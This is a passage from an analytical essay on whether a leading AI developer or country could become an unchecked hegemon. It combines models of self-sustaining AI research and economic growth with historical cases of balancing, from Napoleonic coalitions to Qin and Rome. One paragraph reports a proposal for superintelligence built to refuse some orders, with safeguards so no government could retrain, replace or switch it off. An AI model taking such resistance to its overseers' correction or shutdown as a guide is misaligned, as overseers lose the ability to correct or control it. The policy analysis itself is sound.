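They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. They set the first factor, which corresponds to *r*, at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third factor at 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

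The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point, compounded.

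The recent rate could be higher than that average. If productivity had risen by half over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain had come in the last six, the recent increase would be 18 per cent per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of how fast software efficiency improves differ widely. The following table keeps the other values the same.

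| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | No |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

All three yearly gains come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but the first two cover only pretraining, the initial stage of training an AI model. Someone who prefers the third estimate could use the same growth model to conclude that AI progress already sustains itself. The calculation also leaves out the revenue and data loops, which would strengthen the feedback but work more slowly.

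AI appears to be contributing more to research. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures how much these contributions speed up the development of the next model.

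The loop can also run if AI improves only at AI research. A leader could therefore pull ahead in software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, without its economy or army growing much faster.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first automates AI research can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. It quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

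The same time lag matters more when progress is faster. If a follower stays four months behind a leader that improves *g*-fold a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of *g*^(1/3), which is 1.4 for 3-fold yearly improvement and 4.6 for 100-fold. If the leader doubled its ability every two weeks, it would be ahead by a factor of about 400 with the same lag.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. In October 2025 it had estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points. If Cunningham and colleagues are right about how the index rises with computing power, 8 points are worth about 3.4 times as much effective computing power, which counts both chips and better software. Gaining that much every four months means improving about 40-fold a year, which is between the 3-fold and 100-fold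 examples.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

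These measurements do not show the leaders pulling away, but they may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The lags are also measured between public releases, so they miss any better system that a leader keeps for its own use.

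### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose it starts with 25 per cent of world output, and its continuously compounded annual growth rate exceeds the rest of the world's by *d*. To reach 75 per cent, it must raise the ratio of its output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 3:1, which takes ln(9)/*d* years.

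| Growth advantage per year | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 22 years | 44 years |
| 20 percentage points | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 100 percentage points | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the growth advantage itself increases. If AI and robots could do all work, an economy could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, as Forethought acknowledges. Its illustration uses the formula

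*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is the same for everyone. Suppose a leader with 60 per cent of world output stops trading with the rest and initially grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 7.5 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
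| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The leader gains 7 percentage points in the first five years and 19 in the next four. By year 10 the formula gives it infinite output, so the model must fail before then.

If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as one economy, so the leader must start with more than half of world output to outgrow them. A country with 25 per cent would fall behind a trading bloc with the other 75, provided the bloc had equally good AI. Forethought thinks the United States could exceed half after developing AGI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so they could outgrow the countries they exclude.

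But no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips without foreign help, for example, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Forethought replies that if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share and soon recover. But the losses might not be equal. If a leader with 60 per cent of output lost three-quarters of it while the rest lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 43 per cent and the argument would fail.

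A bloc that outgrows everyone else might later split. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Members that foresee this may refuse to join. Forethought doubts that this concern would stop a bloc united by ideology from forming, and a single country could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

A company would find it much harder to outgrow the world than a country would. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, it would need factories and machines, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth of them. A company that started with $1 trillion worth would have to double its stock every month to overtake the rest of the world in nine months. Forethought guessed that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, and at that rate overtaking would take almost nine years. It later added that an explosion in software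 could produce AI well beyond AGI and make faster doubling more plausible.

### What slows a leader

Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to its own argument. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer, and the announcement made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. To stop this, a leading country would have to prevent its companies from selling their best products abroad.

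Distillation may be less useful in some fields. British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was far behind the leading American models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Closed models often refuse hacking requests, which leaves a follower with fewer answers to copy. Leaks may also become rarer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that once AIs do the research, no human staff will know the secrets and no human spy can join the project.

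Physical industry could spread the gains too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services to foreign manufacturers. German manufacturers that used American AI to build robots would own those robots. But a company with a monopoly on the best AI could charge enough to take most of the profit.

A shortage of chips could limit the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If ideas are useless until tested, a million AI researchers without more chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model and AI makes one of them free, the cost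 falls by half and no further.

New data centres need electricity and local consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such limits help a coalition only if they slow the leader more than its rivals. If chips are scarce everywhere, whoever already has the most chips keeps the advantage.

### Acting too early or too late

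Early in a leader's rise, resistance looks like a waste because the threat is unproven, but by the time the threat is clear, the coalition may be too weak. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. Many governments would not risk a conflict with their main AI supplier at those odds.

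Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real, and the coalition would lose 50 units of value if a hegemon succeeded and give up 10 to resist. Resisting now has an 80 per cent chance of success, so its expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8, which is less than 10. If the coalition waits until it is sure the threat is real, but its chance of success has fallen to 10 per cent by then, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is also less than 10. The coalition therefore never resists, although each decision is sensible at the time.

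A little preparation may let the coalition wait for proof and still act effectively. If spending 2 today kept the later chance of success at 80 per cent, the coalition could wait, then gain 40 and give up 10, for a net gain of 30. It would need to act only one time in five, so the expected gain is 6, or 4 after subtracting the 2 spent on preparation. Preparation might mean keeping control of chipmaking equipment or agreeing in advance what would trigger joint action.

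The speed of AI progress is a poor trigger for coalition action. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast without self-amplification. Measuring the self-amplification directly would be better. Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish for this purpose, such as how much of their research spending goes to running AI systems as researchers, but outsiders currently have almost none of it.

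A declining coalition may also have a reason to act before the leader has done anything wrong. The political scientist Robert Powell explained this kind of preventive action in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose a coalition and a rising leader are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a conflict. The coalition has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 60 to it. Later its chance will be 30 per cent, and the leader will need to give it only 20 to avoid a conflict. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gives the coalition 65, because fighting would destroy 20 of the total. But the leader cannot credibly promise to honour that deal once it is stronger, so the coalition does better to fight now unless it receives at least 40 in advance.

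If the coalition's chance were going to fall only to 65 per cent, a payment of 5 would be enough. Preventive conflict is therefore most likely when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, as it would if AI research became self-sustaining. Powell treats the declining side as one actor, but a coalition would also have to persuade its members to contribute to a conflict over something that had not yet happened.

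Forethought proposes that middle powers bargain while the United States still needs their chips, equipment and diplomatic support against China. It says they should demand lasting access to frontier AI in return, and be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses. Forethought warns that their leverage will shrink the longer they wait. To make American commitments credible, it suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access. It also suggests building superintelligence so that it refuses to help attack other countries. But the allies would have to verify that no American government could retrain the system, replace it or switch it off.

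## Comparative history: how often states have balanced

The longest record of how often threatened actors combine is the history of states facing a rising power.

### Rival predictions

Kenneth Waltz made the boldest claim about balancing in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states balance against any state that is becoming too powerful, because they want above all to survive and no higher authority protects them. One way they do this is to copy that state's methods. He thought states behaved this way in every system of independent states, in every century we know of.

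In *The Origins of Alliances*, Stephen Walt (1987) argued that states respond to threats more than to power, and that most ally against a threatening state rather than try to appease it. A strong state is more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack and seems aggressive. After 1945, for example, Western Europe allied with the United States, the strongest state in the world, against the weaker Soviet Union next door. Walt allowed that very weak states may bandwagon, or side with the threatening state, since their resistance would hardly affect the outcome.

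Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) described two ways balancing goes wrong when there are several great powers. Governments that believe defence is easy each leave the fighting to others, as in the 1930s. Those that believe attack is easy feel they cannot let an ally fall, so they follow it into a war they would rather avoid, as in 1914.

In Walt's account, states that bandwagon, or join the stronger side, do so mostly out of fear. Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that many join for a share of the spoils, even when nobody threatens them. In his book *Unanswered Threats* (2006), he blamed failures to balance on domestic division. He argued that leaders who disagree about the danger, or who fear their opponents at home more than the foreign power, will not ask their citizens for sacrifices.

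William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that states stop balancing once the leader is far enough ahead, to explain why they had not formed an alliance against the United States after the Cold War. He would expect resistance to grow with the leader's power until it becomes futile and then collapse, whereas Waltz would expect it to keep growing.

### Cases outside modern Europe

Balance-of-power theory was built on modern European history, so its success in explaining that history is weak evidence for it. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases from outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), presents the cases at greater length.

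| Case | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and its neighbours | 900–600 BCE | Assyria conquered most of the Middle East, then collapsed |
| Greek city-states and Persia | 5th century BCE | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Greek states and the rise of Rome | around 200 BCE | Rome came to dominate the Mediterranean |
| Rome's constitution and its expansion | Republic and Empire | The same outcome, seen from inside Rome |
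| Ancient India | 600–232 BCE | The Mauryan Empire took most of the subcontinent |
| Ancient China | to 221 BCE | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, then Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China stood at the top of a long-lasting hierarchy |

The researchers wanted cases that had not been used to develop the theory. They treated a group of states as one system if each had to take the others' behaviour into account. They defined hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and classed a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. This is a lower bar than the definition used so far, under which a hegemon is a state that no coalition could constrain. A state counted as balancing only if it was trying to check the potential hegemon of the whole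 system. A state that joined the strongest power against a local enemy counted as bandwagoning, even if it was only defending itself.

Kaufman and colleagues looked at states' behaviour as well as outcomes, because states might balance and still lose. Balance-of-power theory would have failed on outcomes alone, since one state came to dominate in case after case. Wohlforth and colleagues found no general tendency towards balance.

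Some of the proposed reasons why states failed to balance are familiar from the models. Distant states left the fighting to those on the front line, and expanding powers bought off members of opposing coalitions. States were also often unsure which rival was the real danger. Resisting an old hegemon could help a new one rise, and a state might reasonably side with a strong but distant power against a weaker one on its border.

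Copying the leader's methods was harder than Waltz supposed, because a reform that strengthens the state usually takes privileges away from some powerful group, and that group resists. AI holders may face the same resistance. For example, a government that wants to match the leader's use of AI in government ministries might have to override the officials whose jobs would change.

Kaufman and colleagues also emphasise a conqueror's ability to govern what it takes. Expansion weakens a conqueror if new provinces cost more to hold than they yield, but each victory makes the next one easier if it can turn their taxes and recruits into further strength. Better administration and faster communication have therefore let empires grow quickly. AI could have the same effect, because a ruler with enough capable AI agents would depend less on local officials who might rebel or steal.

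New states entering from outside a system have the opposite effect. As an empire expands, peoples beyond its old borders come under pressure, form states and resist. Geography and economic motives had no consistent effect in these cases. The sea helped protect Greece from Persia, but Rome used the Mediterranean as a transport route.

The eight cases are weaker evidence than their number and 2,000-year span suggest. Two concern Rome, so they cover only seven systems, and the Chinese and East Asian systems share a region and a political tradition. Systems that ended in a famous empire may also attract more scholarly attention than those in which small states survived for centuries. Because the researchers tested balancing against power rather than threat, their findings count more against Waltz than against Walt. A few clear failures are still enough to refute a universal law of balancing,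 but not to estimate how often balancing fails.

### Europe, and the exception at sea

States did balance in modern Europe. Levy and Thompson (2002), in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, tested this claim, which scholars had often repeated but rarely checked. They compared the alliances that great powers formed against the leading state with that state's share of the great powers' military strength, and found that balancing depended heavily on that share. According to Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers.

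The relationship at sea was the opposite of that on land. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that as naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. Great powers were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what each kind of power can do to other great powers. A large army can cross a border, seize land and depose a government. A navy can blockade a port, but it can't occupy an inland capital such as Vienna. The leading sea power has usually also been the leading economy, and it built its fleet mainly to protect trade. Other states might resent its terms, but they feared invasion more. They also had reasons to ally with the sea power, because it could help them against a dominant land power, give them access to its markets, and share the gains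 if it won.

The argument concerns threats to other *great* powers, however, and sea powers have harmed weaker societies. Britain, for example, ruled India and much of Africa. Sea powers have also sometimes met opposition, as when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain during the American War of Independence. Levy and Thompson expect sea powers to threaten one another more than they threaten land powers, because they compete for the same markets and routes.

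Counting alliances is also an imperfect way to measure resistance, because it leaves out states that arm alone and includes states that sign a treaty and then do nothing. And since no European land power ever became an unchallengeable hegemon, the European data can't be used to test Wohlforth's prediction that balancing would stop at some still higher share.

### Seven coalitions against France

The wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France are the best-known case of a coalition that succeeded after repeated failure. Most histories count seven coalitions.

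| Coalition | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1792–97 | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, and Austria in 1797 after defeats in Italy |
| Second | 1798–1802 | Russia withdrew, Austria made peace after losing at Marengo and Hohenlinden, and Britain followed |
| Third | 1805 | France captured an Austrian army at Ulm, then beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz |
| Fourth | 1806–07 | France crushed Prussia at Jena and beat Russia at Friedland |
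| Fifth | 1809 | France beat Austria at Wagram |
| Sixth | 1813–14 | The allies took Paris and Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh | 1815 | The allies won at Waterloo |

Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, attributes most of the early departures to defeat in battle. France could conscript mass armies, while its enemies still relied on smaller professional ones. Britain had money and a navy but could not land an army large enough to fight France alone. Russia's army was large but far away. The allies also distrusted one another. Austria, Prussia and Russia quarrelled over Poland, and Tsar Paul I abruptly turned against his allies in 1800.

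France therefore often fought its enemies one at a time, which is an advantage under Lanchester's square law. The Austrians lost at Ulm before the Russians arrived. Prussia stayed out in 1805, then fought at Jena in 1806, after Austria had made peace.

In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-Realist Theory* (1994), the historian Paul Schroeder used this period, among others, to argue against Waltz that threatened states often did something other than balance. Some bandwagoned, some hid, for example by declaring neutrality, and some tried to "transcend" the conflict through a general settlement that would remove its cause. Rosecrance and Lo's *Balancing, Stability, and War* (1996) went further, arguing that states did not balance against Napoleon, although he threatened the European system as much as the Soviet Union later did. By their account, he kept potential opponents from uniting by combining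 threats with rewards for staying out.

Whiteneck replies that a state which makes peace after losing its army has not chosen to bandwagon. Five of the seven states he examined fought France before they submitted. He also argues that their choices depended on Britain, and shows this with a game in which a continental state such as Austria decides whether to join a coalition while France decides whether to threaten or reward it. Each ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Threatening is always France's better choice, so what matters is how Austria ranks its options under threat:

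| Austria's choice under French threat | Britain absent | Britain sends money and troops |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2 | 1 |
| Join | 1 | 4 |

Austria joins only with British help. Whiteneck chose these rankings to fit the history, so the game clarifies his interpretation but doesn't prove it. It still describes a useful role for a large AI holder, which could make resistance safe enough for the others instead of defeating the would-be hegemon alone.

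His account works less well for some of the smaller states. Bavaria sided with Napoleon in 1805, before Austerlitz, and its ruler became a king. Prussia accepted Hanover, which belonged to the British king, before going to war with France. The crown and Hanover look like side payments. In 1812 Austria and Prussia supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia, though after their defeats neither could easily have refused.

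Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 destroyed most of his army. In the language of global games, far fewer opponents could now stop him, and each knew that the others had also seen his losses. Prussia changed sides early in 1813 and Austria followed in August. By then Prussia had reformed its army to mobilise more of its population, and Britain had been fighting on land in Spain and Portugal since 1808. In March 1814 the four main allies promised in the Treaty of Chaumont to keep 150,000 men each in the field and not to make a separate peace. This made it harder for Napoleon to split the alliance by offering one of them favourable terms.

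The coalition needed more than twenty years to win, and it could keep trying because its members survived each defeat. Napoleon took land and money from Austria and Prussia but left them with governments and armies that could fight again. If a victorious AI hegemon could permanently disable its rivals' systems, those rivals might get only one attempt to stop it.

### One history, several counts

How often balancing against France succeeded depends on what counts as one case. Two coalitions succeeded and five failed if each is counted separately, but if the whole struggle is treated as one bid for hegemony, the single attempt to resist it succeeded. Whiteneck counts five British-led coalitions where others count seven, and he dates Prussia's exit from the first to 1793, although Prussia signed its peace treaty in 1795. The result also depends on whether a researcher codes years of neutrality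 as failures to balance or as recovery between wars.

Europe's five centuries also contain few independent tests. A common list of serious bids for dominance has five: the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century, Louis XIV, revolutionary and Napoleonic France, and Germany twice. All five failed. If each bid had independently had a 50 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all five would have been only 3 per cent. At 70 per cent, it would have been 17 per cent. The record therefore makes 50 per cent look too low, but it is compatible with three bids in ten succeeding. The five were not really independent, since England or Britain opposed every one.

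Europe had unusual advantages, too. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that it stayed balanced because new powers kept arriving from its edges, above all Russia and the United States. Britain was rich, hard to invade and more interested in overseas trade than in ruling the continent, so others could accept its help without much fear. European statesmen also came to value a balance of power for its own sake. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, still calls it a puzzle that balancing blocked hegemony in Europe while hegemonies emerged in other continental systems, such as ancient China.

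AI competition is already worldwide, so no outside power can arrive to restore the balance, though a new developer or a state that catches up by copying could play a similar part. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, suggests that at most a "weak" variant of balance-of-power theory can survive the criticism. If so, AI holders can't count on resistance, because its likelihood depends on the conditions.

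### Is a leading AI developer a conqueror or a trader?

A leading AI developer that sells access to its models looks more like a sea power than a land power. Its customers may dislike its prices, but it doesn't take their territory, and they gain from its products. If Levy and Thompson's findings carry over to AI, we should expect few coalitions against such a developer and many governments that want to be its partners. Rival developers would be more likely to resist, as rival sea powers were, because they compete for the same customers.

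A developer or state whose AI could disable other countries' defences, seize their computing power or remove their governments would be closer to a land power. Judging by European history, great powers would often combine against it as it approached dominance, but history elsewhere suggests they might still fail.

The comparison depends more on actors' capabilities than on where they are based. Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, traces the continental and maritime outlooks to geography and classes China and Russia as continental powers, which measure power in land. But a country's borders are a poor guide to what its software can do to a hospital or power grid abroad.

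AI may also blur the distinction between sea powers that trade and land powers that conquer, which was easy to see in the past. Britain would have needed years to build an army that could conquer France, and its neighbours would have noticed. A data centre can use the same chips to serve customers one day and run cyberattacks the next. An AI developer could therefore confine itself to trade until it was able to conquer, so the point at which holders agree to act against it should depend on its capacity as well as its conduct.

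Weak AI holders have reason to worry even if the leader remains a trading power. The great powers rarely united against Britain's dominance at sea, even as Britain colonised weaker countries. If the largest AI holders are secure and profit from trade with the leader, they may likewise see no reason to defend the smaller ones.

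## Two historical cases: the Qin conquest and the rise of Rome

In 350 BCE neither Qin, in western China, nor Rome, in central Italy, was the strongest state in its part of the world. By 221 BCE Qin had conquered all its rivals, and by 146 BCE no state around the Mediterranean could resist Rome. In each case, the rivals together were stronger than the eventual winner for a long time, and they had decades to combine against it.

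### How Qin became strong

In the mid-fourth century BCE, seven large states fought over what is now northern and central China. Qin lay in the west, Qi on the eastern coast, Chu in the south and Yan in the north-east, with Han, Wei and Zhao in between. For three centuries, whenever one state had tried to dominate the rest, others had stopped it. An alliance led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BCE, for example, and when Wei attacked Zhao in the 350s and Han in the 340s, Qi defeated it both times.

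Then Qin succeeded where the others had failed. The political scientist Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, objects to treating this as a strange exception to the balance of power. She argues that states seeking domination and their targets each have their own strategies, and either side can win. Qin won by reforming itself, dividing its enemies and using more ruthless tactics than they did.

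The minister Shang Yang began the reforms in 356 BCE. Qin, which had recently lost land to Wei, copied many measures from Wei and other rivals but applied them more thoroughly. Officials chosen for ability replaced nobles, and the court governed through prefectures, counties, townships and villages, down to the single household. Every registered man received land, paid heavy taxes on it and owed military service. Qin applied selective incentives to the whole population, offering victorious soldiers land, honours and servants and threatening deserters with torture or death.

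Qin began only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221. It won 47 of those 51. According to Hui, the 51 attacks met only eight allied responses.

### The coalitions against Qin

From the 330s BCE, diplomats argued for a "vertical" alliance (*hezong*), a north-to-south chain of states that would hold Qin back. Qin responded with "horizontal" deals (*lianheng*), which tied individual states to Qin and set them against their neighbours. *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (Hui) gives dates for the eight alliances. *A Quantitative Study of Alliance Structures in the Warring States* (Hu, 2015) reconstructs the membership of several from the *Shiji*, Sima Qian's history from around 100 BCE. The ancient accounts disagree about some members, particularly in the alliances of 318 and 241 BCE.

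| Date (BCE) | Members | Result | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | Chu, Yan, Han, Wei, Zhao | Qin badly defeated Han, Wei and Zhao | Disunity in Chu and Yan left the other three exposed |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | The allies broke through Qin's main pass, and Qin sued for peace | Qi made a deal with Qin in 294 so that it could attack the state of Song |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Qin destroyed their best troops in 293 | Military defeat |
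| 287 | Qi, Yan, Han, Wei, Zhao | Qin returned some land without a battle | Qi's king suspected his allies of a plot and recalled his army |
| 276–274 | Han, Wei | Qin defeated both | By 273 Wei and Zhao were attacking Han, which asked Qin for help |
| 259–257 | Zhao, Wei, Chu | The allies saved Zhao's capital, Handan | The siege was over, and in 251 Yan attacked the weakened Zhao |
| 247 | Wei, Zhao, Han, Chu, Yan | The allies drove Qin back to the Yellow River | Qin used bribes to get the allied commander dismissed |
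| 241 | Zhao, Chu, Wei, Han, Yan | Qin repelled the attack | The allies retreated and did not combine again |

No coalition in this list contained all six of Qin's rivals. Qi, which had other states between itself and Qin, joined only two of the eight. Three coalitions defeated Qin in battle, but none took enough of its territory to stop it from trying again, and each dissolved once the immediate danger had passed.

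Qin's rivals also used much of their strength fighting each other. Hui counts 27 wars among the six in the same period, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting a neighbour. In Hu's reconstruction, all seven states stood alone for at least part of the year in 146 of the 233 years from 453 to 221 BCE.

### Deals, bribes and the wrong enemy

The best-known horizontal deal broke up an alliance between Qi and Chu, then the two strongest states. In about 312 BCE Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is roughly half a kilometre) to leave the alliance. The king left before receiving the land, and Qin then handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king attacked Qin twice without help from Qi, was defeated both times, and lost 600 *li* of his own land.

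A generation later the other states did combine effectively, but against Qi. Qi had looked like the leading power since 341 BCE, and it alarmed the other states by conquering Song in 286. Two years later Qin joined Yan, Zhao and others in a coalition that crushed it. Hui argues that Qin became the unmistakable threat only then, when most of the states that might have stopped it were already much weaker. Even then Zhao, which still had a strong army, made peace with Qin in 279 so that Qin could invade Chu without worrying about an attack from behind.

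Around 270 BCE the adviser Fan Sui criticised Qin for marching across Han and Wei to attack distant Qi. He proposed befriending distant states and attacking near ones, because land bordering Qin was easier to keep. The distant states would have little reason to object until their neighbours had been conquered. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare describes this as a change from opportunistic raids to a plan for conquering one state at a time.

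The plan's first major test was at Changping. In 262 BCE Qin cut off a northern province of Han, whose governor offered it to Zhao rather than surrender to Qin. Zhao accepted and held out against Qin's army for two years. According to Sima Qian, Zhao ran short of food and asked Qi for grain, and Qi refused despite an adviser's warning that Zhao shielded Qi as lips protect teeth. Meanwhile, Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to get Zhao's cautious commander replaced. The new commander attacked, and Qin surrounded and destroyed his army in 260 BCE.

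Qin then besieged Handan and announced that it would next attack whoever came to help. The threat frightened the king of Wei into halting his army on the way, and his brother, Lord Xinling, had to seize command before Wei and Chu could break the siege in 257. Qin already held about half the territory of the system by then, and Hui judges that the other six states together could no longer match it. But she points out that the coalition of 247, the only one with a unified command, still defeated Qin. Lord Xinling commanded that coalition too, but lost his position after Qin paid people at the Wei court to spread the rumour that he wanted the throne.

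Qin began its final campaigns in 236 BCE. Its strategist Li Si expected the other states to unite at last out of desperation, so he combined the attacks with large bribes to their ministers. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223 and Yan in 222. Qi's chief minister had taken Qin's money and advised his king neither to help the others nor to prepare for war, and Qi surrendered in 221 almost without a fight.

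The six states could also resist by copying Qin's reforms. All had introduced some of them earlier, but after 284 BCE every state except Zhao was trying to rebuild after heavy defeats. Qin made this harder by killing captured soldiers in large numbers, so that a defeated state could not soon raise another army.

### How Rome turned enemies into soldiers

Rome also became strong by reorganising people, though in a very different way. In 338 BCE it defeated a league of its Latin neighbours, dissolved the league and made a separate settlement with each town. Some towns received full Roman citizenship, some received citizenship without the vote, and others became allies. As Rome conquered the rest of Italy, it made most communities allies. They kept their local governments and paid no tribute, but had to supply soldiers for Rome's wars.

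Ancient republics were usually small and vulnerable to empires. Kaufman and colleagues report the political scientist Daniel Deudney's view that these republics could compensate by forming stable confederations, although the members would still face collective-action problems. Rome's Italian alliances reduced these problems because each ally had a treaty with Rome and Rome decided when to fight. Deudney looks for the causes of Rome's expansion in its constitution, and his chapter in the same book takes its title from Machiavelli's description of Rome as a republic for expansion.

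The Greek historian Polybius reports that Rome and its allies had more than 700,000 men fit for the infantry and 70,000 for the cavalry in 225 BCE. The Carthaginian general Hannibal had about 26,000 men left after crossing the Alps in 218. He could not defeat Rome unless its allies deserted, so he released their captured soldiers without ransom and said he had come to free Italy.

Hannibal's best chance came in 216 BCE, when he destroyed a huge Roman army at Cannae. Ancient estimates of the dead range from about 48,000 to 70,000. Capua, the second city of Italy, and much of the south joined him. But most of central Italy and all the Latin colonies (towns that Rome had founded at strategic points) stayed loyal, and Rome raised new armies.

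Loyalty to Rome is only part of the explanation. Michael Fronda argues in *Between Rome and Carthage* (2010) that many southern cities decided according to local rivalries. When Capua joined Hannibal, neighbours that feared a stronger Capua had a reason to stay with Rome. Winning one city could therefore make its rivals less likely to join him. Allies also knew that Rome would punish deserters, as it did when it retook Capua in 211. The alliance was under strain by 209, when twelve of the thirty Latin colonies said they had no more men or money to give, but it lasted until Hannibal left Italy.

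### The Greeks invite Rome in

According to Polybius, a politician named Agelaus warned a Greek peace conference in 217 BCE that the winner of the war between Rome and Carthage would not stop at Italy and Sicily. He urged the Greeks to end their own wars before "the clouds in the west" reached them, but within a few years they were fighting each other again.

The crucial moment came around 200 BCE, when Egypt, one of three great powers in the eastern Mediterranean, had a child king and a rebellion at home. Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III, who ruled the Seleucid empire from Syria to Iran, reportedly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions. Philip's attacks in the Aegean threatened the trading republic of Rhodes and the small kingdom of Pergamum. Both sent envoys to Rome, and Athens also asked for help. Rome's assembly, exhausted by the war with Hannibal, at first rejected a new war but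 later approved it.

In *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006), the historian Arthur Eckstein treats this as a crisis caused by the sudden collapse of a balance among three powers. The smaller states did balance, but against Philip and Antiochus, and Rome was the strongest partner they could find. Rome's later enemies seldom helped one another.

| Rome's war (BCE) | Main enemy | What other powers did |
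|---|---|---|
| 218–201 | Carthage | Macedon allied with Hannibal in 215, but Rome paid Greek allies with captured land to keep it busy at home |
| 200–197 | Macedon | Antiochus used the war to seize cities in Asia Minor, while Pergamum, Rhodes and the Aetolian League of Greek states fought for Rome |
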